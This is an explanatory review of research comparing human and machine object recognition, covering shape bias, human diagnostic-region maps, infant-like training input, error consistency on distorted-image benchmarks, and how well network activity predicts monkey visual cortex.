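Silhouettes and outlines leave out the shading that helps people see an object as solid. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) restored that shading in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories from 12 angles each, and covered every view with 100 textures from objects in the same categories. Each of the 120,000 combinations came in two versions, one with shading and shadows and one with just the texture filling the object's outline.

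On average, five networks gave the shape answer for 35 percent of the outline images and the texture answer for 27 percent. With shading, they gave the shape answer for 46 percent and the texture answer for 19 percent. Four of the five favoured shape even without shading, which is further evidence against a general texture bias. People named the shape correctly for 87 percent of the images without shading and 92 percent with it. They could also name the texture in 56 percent of the outline images.

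However, the people and the networks did different tasks. People were told to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another, while each network gave a single answer that the researchers checked against both. Cutler and colleagues reply that the networks would score only a little over 60 percent even if every texture answer counted as a shape answer. That is a good reply about accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about preference, because people were told which cue to follow.

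To make the tasks more alike, the researchers took the best of the five networks, a vision transformer, and retrained only its last layer to name shapes and ignore textures. Its accuracy on shaded images increased from 62 percent to 97.7 percent. The unchanged earlier layers must already have carried much of the necessary information. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the network trained on most of the test images, and the held-out images probably showed the same 100 objects in other textures or poses.

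Shading also seemed to help people and networks in different ways. People recognized objects from familiar angles with 95 percent accuracy, with or without shading. From unfamiliar angles, such as from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85 to 94 percent. It raised the networks' accuracy by 12 points for familiar views and 8 for unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. But people had little room to improve on familiar views, so the contrast could partly be a ceiling effect.

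### The regions people find diagnostic

All of these experiments use unnatural images, and a network may fail on them only because it has never seen anything similar. ClickMe, an online game, lets researchers compare people and networks on ordinary photographs. Players teach a virtual student to recognise an object by marking the parts of the picture that identify it (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). Averaging many players' marks gives a map of what people find diagnostic. For the photograph of the dog, the map might be brightest over the face and dark over the lawn.

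The corresponding map for a network is an attribution map. To make one, the researchers calculate how much the network's decision would change if each pixel changed slightly, then smooth the result. They compare the two maps with Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of importance. For *n* locations whose ranks differ by *d*ᵢ, and with no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

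Suppose people rank four regions of a dog photo in the order face, legs, tail, lawn. A network with the order legs, face, tail, lawn has rank differences of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its Spearman correlation with the human ranking is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A network with the order lawn, face, legs, tail has a correlation of 1 − 72/60, or −0.2, even though it ranks the dog's parts in the same order as people do.

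People don't agree perfectly with one another either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeatedly split the players into two random halves and found that the halves' maps had an average correlation of 0.66. Dividing a network's average correlation by this number shows how close it comes to the level of agreement between people, so a network with an average of 0.33 would score 0.5.

As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their maps at first grew more similar to the human maps, but Linsley and colleagues found that this trend later reversed. The closest match was a ResNet trained against adversarial images, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Alignment fell steeply among networks more accurate than that. The researchers argue that the most accurate networks have learned other features that predict the label, such as background textures and statistics of the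 whole image, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage this.

This finding can be true even though some of the newest networks came closest to people in the results for rearranged patches, since a network may be sensitive to the arrangement of a dog's parts and also use the lawn. The maps are also imperfect measures. An attribution map shows the effect of tiny changes to pixels, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole region, and players mark what they believe is diagnostic. Linsley and colleagues report that the marked regions helped people classify objects more than merely eye-catching regions did, so the players' beliefs were at least partly correct.

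Researchers can also train networks on the human maps. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) introduced the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the training error. This term grows when the network's map differs from the human map, at both coarse and fine scales, so a network that labels a dog correctly because of the lawn around it still has an error to reduce.

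This training directly rewards agreement with the maps, so better agreement is weak evidence that the network has become more like a person in general. Effects on other tests are more informative. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks respond to adversarial images in a more human way and better predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. People's choices of diagnostic regions therefore provide information about vision that category labels alone don't.

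### Infant-like visual input

Networks usually train on sharp, colourful photographs from the start, whereas a newborn's vision is blurry, low in contrast and nearly colourless. Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested whether this difference explains why people rely more on shape than networks do (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025). They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training images, which progressed from what a newborn sees to what an adult sees.

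Blur and colour were simple to adjust. For contrast, the program broke each image into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deleted the patterns whose power fell below a threshold:

*T* = β*P*(1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1).

Here *P* is the power of the strongest pattern, *C* is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, *t* is age in months, and β and λ are constants. If *C* is 0 at birth and β is 0.0001, one of the values the researchers tried, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. When *C* reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the program keeps the whole image.

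An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. One version of the developmental training raised these to 0.70 and 65.0 percent. Another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a third reached 0.90, about the level of young children. Shape bias was lower when the researchers presented the same stages of vision in random order, so the order had an effect beyond that of the variety of images.

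Of the three components tested, contrast sensitivity had the largest effect. Developing it alone gave the network a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.85 for all three together. Lu and colleagues suggest that high-contrast patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while low-contrast ones carry texture. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, so it has longer to influence what the network learns.

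Shape bias is a flawed measure, so a second test is important. It used scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape, which people recognise easily. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7 percent of images, one trained on repainted photographs in 14.3 percent, and the most shape-biased developmental network in 36.2 percent. This large improvement shows that training on infant-like input did more than suppress texture. It narrowed the gap with people, but the network still got the shape wrong in nearly two-thirds of images.

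A simpler experiment suggests how early experience could have a lasting effect. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, trained a modified AlexNet on blurry grey images for the first half of training and sharp colour images for the second. Many of its first-layer filters came to respond to coarse patterns and ignore colour, as magnocellular cells do. These are one of two main types of cell in the early visual pathway. Parvocellular cells, the other type, respond to finer detail, and most also respond to colour.

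The network also had a stronger shape bias than one trained on sharp colour images throughout. Removing fewer than a quarter of its filters, starting with those least sensitive to colour, eliminated this bias. Removing as many of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. The coarse, colourless filters had therefore remained after 100 further training passes through sharp colour images, and the network still depended on them to use shape.

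Lu and colleagues found that, without the contrast changes, blur and reduced colour raised shape bias only to 0.44. Part of the reason may be timing, since human vision sharpens early in life, while Vogelsang and colleagues kept their images blurry for half of training. Both experiments used photographs collected for training classifiers, which don't reproduce what an infant sees. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) comes closer by training networks without labels on videos of objects, with the colour and sharpness of the videos improving over time. These networks coped better with degraded images and showed some of the developmental patterns found in biological vision.

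## Whether they make the same mistakes

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 out of 100 photographs correctly. They might both fail on the same 20, perhaps because those photographs are dark or show only part of the object. Or each might correctly label all 20 that the other gets wrong. Their accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case they must process the images differently.

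Shared mistakes are some evidence that two systems work alike, but they can have other causes. Almost any method would misclassify a very dark photograph, and an error in the answer key can make two correct answers count as mistakes. Some mistakes will also coincide by chance, so researchers first need to know how much overlap to expect from chance alone.

### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It applies a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

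κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Suppose a person is right on 80 percent of images and a model on 90 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If the observed agreement is 0.82, then κ = (0.82 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. In a set of 100 images, both would be wrong on 6, compared with the 2 expected by chance.

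A value of 1 means the two are right and wrong on the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts. Most of the agreement in the example comes from images that both got right. *Beyond accuracy* explains that when two classifiers are both accurate, the images both get right provide little evidence about their strategies, and the few errors are the most informative trials.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a model in which one classifier copies another's result on a share *p* of the images and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. If *e* is the expected agreement, the observed agreement is *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*, and the formula gives κ = *p*. A κ of 0.31 between two equally accurate classifiers therefore matches the κ they would have if one copied the other on 31 percent of the images.

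When the accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. The model in the example makes 10 errors per 100 images and the person makes 20. Even if all 10 of the model's errors fell on images the person also missed, the agreement would be 0.90 and κ only 0.62. If one classifier never errs, κ is 0 regardless of the other's errors. A network that is much more accurate than people can therefore have a low κ simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

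The measure also ignores which wrong answer each classifier gave. If a person calls a dog a cat and the network calls it a bicycle, they count as agreeing.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

People make few mistakes on clear photographs, so researchers need harder images. Many use model-vs-human, a public benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The images come from ImageNet and show objects in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Twelve of the 17 experiments distort the photographs to different degrees, for example by adding noise or inverting the colours. The others use sketches, silhouettes, outlines, repainted photographs, and images whose shape and texture conflict.

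People see each image for 200 milliseconds, then see a noise pattern meant to suppress recurrent processing, and then choose one of the 16 categories. Each experiment typically has four to six participants. The benchmark scores a network by averaging its κ with each person, then averaging across the levels of each distortion, and then across the experiments.

*Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) summarises early results in which standard networks made many more errors than people on distorted images. The networks missed different images, including some that every person recognised, and correctly identified some that every person missed. Networks trained on far larger collections of images matched or exceeded human accuracy, and their errors became somewhat more like people's. The amount of training data mattered more than the type of network. None of the most human-like networks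 had recurrent connections or other features copied from biology, so more human-like errors don't require a more brain-like mechanism.

Klein and colleagues later checked how reliable such scores are by repeatedly drawing random samples from the benchmark's existing answers and recalculating the scores for people and 52 networks. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with them. But the order of the networks was much less certain, because every network's 95 percent confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Brain-Score, a well-known ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, uses the same human answers. On its error consistency ranking, any of the top ten networks could have been the second best.

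The uncertainty is large because a few images can change κ considerably. In simulations with 400 images, Klein and colleagues found that the confidence interval for a single pair of classifiers was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and networks. They recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier, with accuracy near 75 percent. The benchmark's averages draw on many more answers than a single pair provides, so they show the overall gap clearly but not small differences between networks.

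### What happens when the network's input is blurred

Imagen, a Google program that makes pictures from written descriptions, had one of the most human-like scores when used as a classifier, with an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 0.99. Most image classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn only to assign labels to images. Imagen was used as a generative classifier, which learns what images of each category look like and picks the category that best accounts for the image it is given.

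The researchers who reported this in 2023 suggested the cause might be generative training, or the noise that programs like Imagen learn to remove. Some neuroscientists think the brain also recognises objects by modelling how images arise, and Imagen's score seemed to support that view.

Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler difference. Imagen shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, while the networks it was compared with received 224 by 224. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, much as blurring does. To test whether this explained the result, they gave blurred images to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a discriminative vision transformer trained on images and captions. They also shrank images to Imagen's size and enlarged them again. They didn't retrain the network, and they compared its answers with those of people who had seen the images without the added blur.

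| Classifier | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

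Blurring reduced the gap between OpenCLIP's score and the human score from 0.15 to 0.06. OpenCLIP then scored higher than Imagen, so a network doesn't need generative training to score that high. Almost all the other networks improved too. A ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with blurred input and no new training, while the 2023 researchers had retrained a ResNet-50 on noisy images to reach 0.78.

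The best blur had a width of 2.5 pixels. Stronger blurring removed more texture and so raised shape bias further, but error consistency began to fall. To find the learned filter in the last row, Wolff and colleagues searched for the mixture of coarse and fine detail that best reproduced people's pattern of right and wrong answers. Like blurring, the filter kept mostly coarse detail. They fitted and tested it on the same images, so its slight lead over ordinary blurring may not be real.

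The amount of blur has a plausible biological explanation. Contrast sensitivity, a measure of how faint stripes can be before people stop seeing them, depends on how fine the stripes are and how long they are visible. At short exposures people become relatively less sensitive to fine stripes, so much of the detail in a brief image is lost before it can affect their answers. Wolff and colleagues used measurements from 1979 to estimate sensitivity at 200 milliseconds. The blur that best fitted this estimate was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that had given the highest error consistency. Filtering the images with the estimated sensitivity gave a score of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the score for the best blur.

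This is good evidence that part of the gap between people and networks came from their input rather than their strategy. The network had sharp images, while people had a glimpse with less usable detail. Lu and colleagues had also found that contrast sensitivity mattered most when they trained networks on infant-like images, but their method changed what the networks learned, whereas this experiment kept the network's weights the same.

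### The cost in accuracy

Blurring reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, exactly the human average. This could partly explain the result, because κ can reach higher values when two classifiers are equally accurate. Wolff and colleagues found that OpenCLIP networks tended to have the highest error consistency when their accuracy was close to people's.

But matching accuracy isn't enough by itself to raise κ. Suppose OpenCLIP had dropped to 72 percent by turning some of its correct answers into errors at random. If we treat the benchmark as one large set of images, its κ with people would have fallen from 0.28 to about 0.24, because the new errors would have been unrelated to human errors. Since κ rose to 0.37, the blur must have added errors largely on images that people also missed and removed errors largely on images that people recognised.

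The reason they fell there is less clear. The distortion may have forced the network to use the same coarse features as people, or some images may be hard for any observer to recognize without fine detail. A useful control would be to reduce accuracy to 72 percent with another distortion and see whether κ rises as much. Wolff and colleagues tried removing coarse detail instead of fine detail, which lowered error consistency, but accuracy fell too far for this to be a good control.

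They argue that some conflict between accuracy and similarity is unavoidable. A network that recognises more images than people do probably uses features that people don't, so its errors will differ from theirs. The highest possible error consistency on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 percent. This exceeds the human average of 0.43 because a single set of answers can be closer to everyone's than people's answers are to each other. Even the best filtered network is well short of the maximum.

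Blurring may also be less helpful for comparisons with people who have more time, because they would see finer detail and move their eyes around the image. They would also make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them would come from lapses of attention or pressing the wrong key, so κ would be a poor measure of how they see.

### Generative and discriminative training

The blurring experiment removed one reason to think that generative training makes networks more human-like, but it didn't test the training directly. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* by varying the training while keeping the architecture and training images the same.

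Their method uses information that an ordinary classifier discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 5, 4 and 3 for dog, wolf and cat give the same result as scores of 2, 1 and 0. Training can therefore use the overall level of the scores to represent how plausible the whole image is. The measure of plausibility is

log Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

which is 2.41 for the lower set of scores and 5.41 for the higher set. Discriminative training adjusts the differences so that the right label wins. Generative training raises the plausibility of real images and lowers it for images that the program generates from the network itself.

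Chang Ortega and colleagues combined discriminative and generative training, using a setting, α, that runs from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). They trained 11 networks with different values of α and compared them with people on six tests. Error consistency was highest at an intermediate α, though still below Imagen's. Intermediate values were also best on the other five tests. The best α was about 0.3 for matching the regions that people mark as diagnostic in ClickMe, and about 0.8 for matching how people's answers divide when an image is ambiguous.

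In a 2021 study, a generative network predicted people's judgments of surface gloss better than a discriminative network did, but the two had different architectures. When Chang Ortega and colleagues later used the same architecture for both, the purely discriminative version did better than the purely generative one, and an equal mixture of the two did best.

No test favoured either extreme, but this is weak evidence for mixed training. Nine of the 11 settings lie between the extremes, so six settings picked at random would all fall between them about 30 percent of the time. A purely generative network also never learns to assign labels, so it was bound to do badly at classification. Comparing purely discriminative networks with mixed ones is more informative, and in that comparison a moderate amount of generative training did make errors more human-like.

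Generative training may help for some of the same reasons as blurring. Chang Ortega and colleagues took images whose shape and texture conflicted and gradually altered them to be more plausible according to each network. With the more generative networks, fine texture faded and the overall shape remained. If those networks already rely less on fine detail, blurring their input would help them less, but nobody has tested this yet.

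The two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable. Chang Ortega and colleagues put error consistency between people at about 0.39, while Wolff and colleagues put it at 0.43. That difference is almost half as large as the improvement from blurring.

### How the level of difficulty changes the comparison

The benchmark averages over distortions that range from barely noticeable to so severe that people are guessing, so it could miss that a network resembles people at one level of severity and not at another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted the benchmark's images by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy. It converted each accuracy *a* to log-odds, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), then measured how far the average for each distortion fell below the average for undistorted images, in units of the standard deviation for undistorted images.

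Suppose people classify 95 percent of clear images correctly and 80 percent of noisy ones. The log odds of a correct answer are then 2.94 and 1.39. If the standard deviation of the log odds for clear images is 0.5, the score for noise is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1. These scores put blur, noise and low contrast on one scale, unlike the settings in the image-editing program.

The scores fell into four groups, from those for nearly undistorted images to those for images that people couldn't recognise. Xu and colleagues left out the unrecognisable images when they ranked the networks, because errors on them aren't very informative. They also measured how often two classifiers gave the same wrong label when both were wrong, which error consistency leaves out, and averaged the two measures.

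On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on clear images. On severely distorted images, the transformers resembled people more. Networks trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels. When a person and a network both misclassified a mildly distorted image, several networks agreed with the person on the wrong label almost as much as people agreed with each other. But in overall similarity of errors, no network came close to the agreement between people.

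People's errors also differed more from one person to the next as the distortions became more severe. When the distortions were mild, people tended to misclassify the same images and often gave the same wrong label, which suggests that something in the image misled them.

Differences in accuracy complicate the ranking for severe distortions. The error consistency (κ) of convolutional networks approached zero under heavy noise and blur. But if a network is right on only one image in 16, the rate expected from guessing, and a person is right on half, their κ can't exceed 0.125, even if the person recognises every image that the network gets right. A near-zero κ may therefore mean only that the network has stopped recognising anything. The result for mild distortions is more interesting, because the transformers' greater accuracy on clear images didn't make their errors more human-like.

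Xu and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from architecture and how much from training, because CLIP and similar networks differ from the others in both. They also usually train on many more images.

### Performance and competence

These experiments raise the general problem of how to make a fair comparison. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished what a system does on a particular test, its performance, from what it knows or can do, its competence. A person who misreads a word flashed for 50 milliseconds can still read, and a network that never answers "mug" may represent mugs well but have no such label among its outputs. A fair test therefore gives both systems the same limits as far as possible.

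*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), a study from the University of Plymouth, followed Firestone's advice. It used 600 photographs from ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects from odd angles and in unexpected places. Twenty-five people saw every photograph twice, once for 50 milliseconds and once for 200, with a mask after each viewing, and chose among ten categories. The researchers restricted the networks to the same categories, which for most networks meant retraining the final layer.

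People classified 92 percent of images correctly when they saw each one for 200 milliseconds, and 86 percent at 50 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, they were clearly more accurate than every convolutional network. They also did better than one of two vision transformers, but the evidence suggested no difference between people and the other transformer or CoCa, a network trained on images and text. At 50 milliseconds, CoCa and both transformers scored slightly higher than people, though the evidence for a real difference was weak.

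People were about as accurate when naming objects freely as when choosing from a list, but the networks did worse at free naming unless the researchers retrained them. Cutting the object out of its background helped both people and networks. In a further experiment, only CoCa's order of category difficulty matched that of people.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* may be biased by its choice of categories. The researchers chose three that were difficult for the networks, four that were moderate and three that were easy, without considering how difficult they were for people. Choosing them by human difficulty might have produced a different gap.

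The right limit on viewing time depends on the purpose of the comparison. A scientist testing whether a feedforward network resembles the first moments of human vision should show each image only briefly. Someone deciding whether a network can replace an inspector should let the inspector look for as long as the job allows.

The distinction between performance and competence can also become an excuse, since a defender of either side could blame any failure on some limit of the test. That explanation is convincing only if removing the supposed limit, or imposing it on the other side, changes the result. When Wolff and colleagues imposed a human limit on the network, its errors became more human-like, but a gap remained.

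### Current multimodal models

Most of this research tests programs that choose from a fixed list of categories. Current multimodal models answer open questions about images and outperform most people on many tasks, but they still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, some with images and some with text only. To answer one, a model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires it to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

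The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models in the study were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, and all five scored 100 percent when they only had to succeed once in four attempts. But they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4 percent, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

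In Firestone's terms, the best models have the competence to answer these questions, but their performance is unreliable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. Many of the errors therefore probably arise in processing the image rather than in reasoning about it.

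The percentages don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. They also selected questions that people would find simple, so that failures would be surprising.

For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked human performance more strictly, keeping only questions that three people had independently answered correctly. They then removed the questions that current models could reliably solve. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6 percent of the remaining 2,876 questions correctly within three attempts. It scored 83.4 percent on telling similar things apart but only 27.5 percent on counting. These scores are low partly because the questions that models could reliably solve had been removed, but they still show that current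 models make many visual errors that people easily avoid.

Error consistency is of little use when people get every question right, because κ is then 0 for any model that makes a mistake, whatever the mistake. Researchers can instead compare the causes of failure. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests models on visual questions that require intuition about a scene, sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models into 11 causes, such as misidentifying an object or working out the wrong viewpoint. On the 503 tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of the models that failed a task did so for the same reason.

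This suggests that current multimodal models share many weaknesses. The evidence is limited because one AI model, Claude Opus 5, assigned the causes of all the errors. Also, a question with one tempting wrong answer would produce the same error in very different systems, and people who failed those questions might have made the same errors too.

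## Whether their internal responses match

Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, so brain recordings allow a more direct test. Researchers can show the same photographs to a monkey and a network and check whether activity in one corresponds to activity in the other. However, a network layer may have thousands of units, electrodes record at most a few hundred neurons at a time, and nobody knows which unit should match which neuron. Researchers mostly handle this by predicting the neurons' responses from the units' responses, or by comparing matrices that show how similarly each system responds to different pictures.

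### Predicting neurons from network units

Suppose an electrode in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex records how strongly one neuron responds to each photograph. No single network unit is likely to behave exactly like that neuron, so researchers look for a weighted sum of units that does. If unit *j* has activity *a*ⱼ(*x*) for image *x*, the predicted response is

*r̂*(*x*) = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ(*x*).

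Linear regression finds the weights *w*ⱼ and the constant *b* that bring the predictions as close as possible to the recorded responses. For example, say a network has only two units and *b* is 0. A photo of a dog gives the units activities of 2 and 1, and the neuron fires 50 times a second. A photo of a car gives 0 and 3, and the neuron fires 30 times a second. Weights of 20 and 10 fit both photos exactly. If a new photo gives activities of 1 and 2, the predicted rate is 40 times a second.

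Researchers predict recorded brain responses by putting weights on the activity of a network's units. They fit the weights on some images and score the predictions on others, because a real network often has more units than the experiment has images, and that many weights can nearly always match the responses used to fit them. The score, called the network's neural predictivity, measures how well its internal activity predicts brain responses to new images.

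A neuron responds a little differently each time the same photo appears, and no model can predict that noise. Researchers therefore usually score a model by the share it predicts of the explainable variance, which is the part that repeats from one viewing to the next. If a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 8 is explainable, a model that accounts for 4 scores 50%.

### Comparing similarity matrices

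The other method doesn't match units to neurons at all. It asks whether the two systems treat the same pairs of images as alike. For images *x* and *y*, researchers take the pattern of activity each one produces and compute a dissimilarity, often

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − correlation between the two patterns.

Measuring how differently a system responds to the two images in every pair gives a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. A set of 100 images has 4,950 pairs. Researchers make one table for the brain and one for the network, then correlate the two.

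For images of a dog, a wolf and a car, the brain's dissimilarities might be 0.2 for dog and wolf, 0.9 for dog and car, and 0.8 for wolf and car, while the network's might be 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Both systems treat the dog and the wolf as the most alike, but they order the other two pairs differently, so the rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities is 0.5.

Because the tables contain only dissimilarities, they can come from different kinds of instruments. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) compared an eight-layer network with people's brain scans, which show where activity occurs, and with magnetic recordings, which give a new table every millisecond. Later layers of the network corresponded to later brain responses and to areas further along the visual pathway.

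This version of the method has no weights to fit, so a close match is unlikely to be an accident. But it can be too strict, because a network with all the right features in the wrong proportions would score poorly. Some researchers therefore reweight the features first, which brings back the flexibility of regression.

### The founding result

In 2014 most models of inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicted its responses badly. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that were good at recognising objects and checked whether those networks also predicted neural responses.

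The researchers recorded responses to 5,760 images at 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The images showed computer-rendered objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied greatly in position, size and angle, and each appeared on a randomly chosen scene, so the background gave no clue to the category. The researchers then generated thousands of small convolutional networks by varying 57 settings, including the number of layers and the size of the receptive fields. They drew 2,016 of these networks at random, found 2,043 by searching for networks that classified accurately, and 1,876 by searching for networks that predicted IT responses well.

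Accuracy and neural predictivity had a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among the networks from the search for accuracy, even though that search used no neural data. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as the networks the researchers had selected to predict it.

Yamins and colleagues then built a more accurate network with four layers, using a separate set of objects and backgrounds to choose its design. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Each layer predicted IT better than the one before it, and the middle layers predicted V4 well.

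The network and IT share information about the images beyond their categories. IT neurons respond more to some categories than to others, so any accurate classifier might have predicted their responses as well as the network did. To check, the researchers used an imaginary observer that knew every image's category perfectly and nothing else. It predicted IT responses better than chance but clearly worse than the network did. The network's designers had built in the local filters and stacked layers, but not this similarity.

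### The reversal

The result suggested that better classifiers would continue to be better models of the brain. Researchers could track this over time with Brain-Score, the public ranking that tests each new network on private data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. Its IT benchmark includes the recordings that Yamins and colleagues used.

Linsley and colleagues plotted the Brain-Score entries' IT scores against their ImageNet accuracy. The two rose together until accuracy reached about 70 percent, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variance in IT. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted IT less well.

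Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, and the origins of many entries are unknown. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library, all of which used standard code and were last trained on ImageNet. They also used different recordings, made in the back part of IT while monkeys looked at different places in natural photographs. To compare the networks' accuracy fairly with people's, they used a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels for one picture. On that test, 111 networks, or 30 percent, were as accurate as people, and 4 were more accurate.

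The trend reversed again. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT no more closely than MobileNetV3, from 2019. The researchers then split the networks at the turning point. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and those trained on more data tended to match IT better. Among the more accurate ones, none of the properties the researchers examined went with a better match, including the number of layers, the number of weights, the variety of training data and whether the network was convolutional or a transformer.

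Linsley and colleagues attribute this reversal, like the one in their ClickMe results, to a change in the features that the most accurate networks use. They add that some of the new features may be hard for biological vision to exploit.

That explanation fits the data, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The published trend lines follow the best networks at each level of accuracy, so they depend on relatively few cases. The Brain-Score procedure also compresses a network's activity before the regression, keeping only the directions in which it varies most. If very large networks represent the features relevant to IT in directions with little variance, compression could discard them and make the match look worse than it is. The test images in the older recordings are also odd composites, but this can't fully explain the fall, since natural photographs gave the same pattern.

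The evidence that classifiers' match to neurons has levelled off is stronger than the evidence that it has fallen. In the review *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) notes that Brain-Score results for vision have stayed at similar levels for ten years, with about half of the variance in IT unexplained. Mineault also cites a 2025 study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which more training data kept making networks' behaviour more human-like while the match to neurons levelled off. Either way, engineers can't expect a network to model IT better just because it classifies images better.

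### Whether prediction shows shared features

A model that explained all of the variance might still work differently from the brain. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, which was published with many commentaries.

Bowers and colleagues first object that the images in these experiments don't separate the features that could explain a good prediction. Suppose an IT neuron responds to the shape of a dog and a network unit responds to fur. Nearly every dog in the image set has fur, so the unit predicts the neuron well. Testing on new images doesn't reveal this difference, because the new dogs have fur too. A bronze statue of a dog, which has the shape but no fur, would reveal it if the image set included one. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that test hypotheses by changing one feature at a time, as psychologists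 do, instead of contests to predict the most variance.

They also object that networks don't reproduce the results of many existing psychology experiments. People rely on global shape, on the relations between an object's parts, and on rules for grouping lines into figures. In uncrowding, for example, people find it hard to see which way a small pair of lines is offset when a square surrounds them, but easier when the square is one of a row of squares, apparently because the squares group together, separate from the lines. Standard convolutional networks don't show this effect. Bowers and colleagues conclude that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

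Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (2023) that each choice of architecture, training images and goal produces a network with its own predictions. If AlexNet fails at uncrowding, that refutes AlexNet as a model of human vision but is only weak evidence about a network with recurrent connections or different training. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), added that networks change quickly and that newer ones have often succeeded where earlier ones failed.

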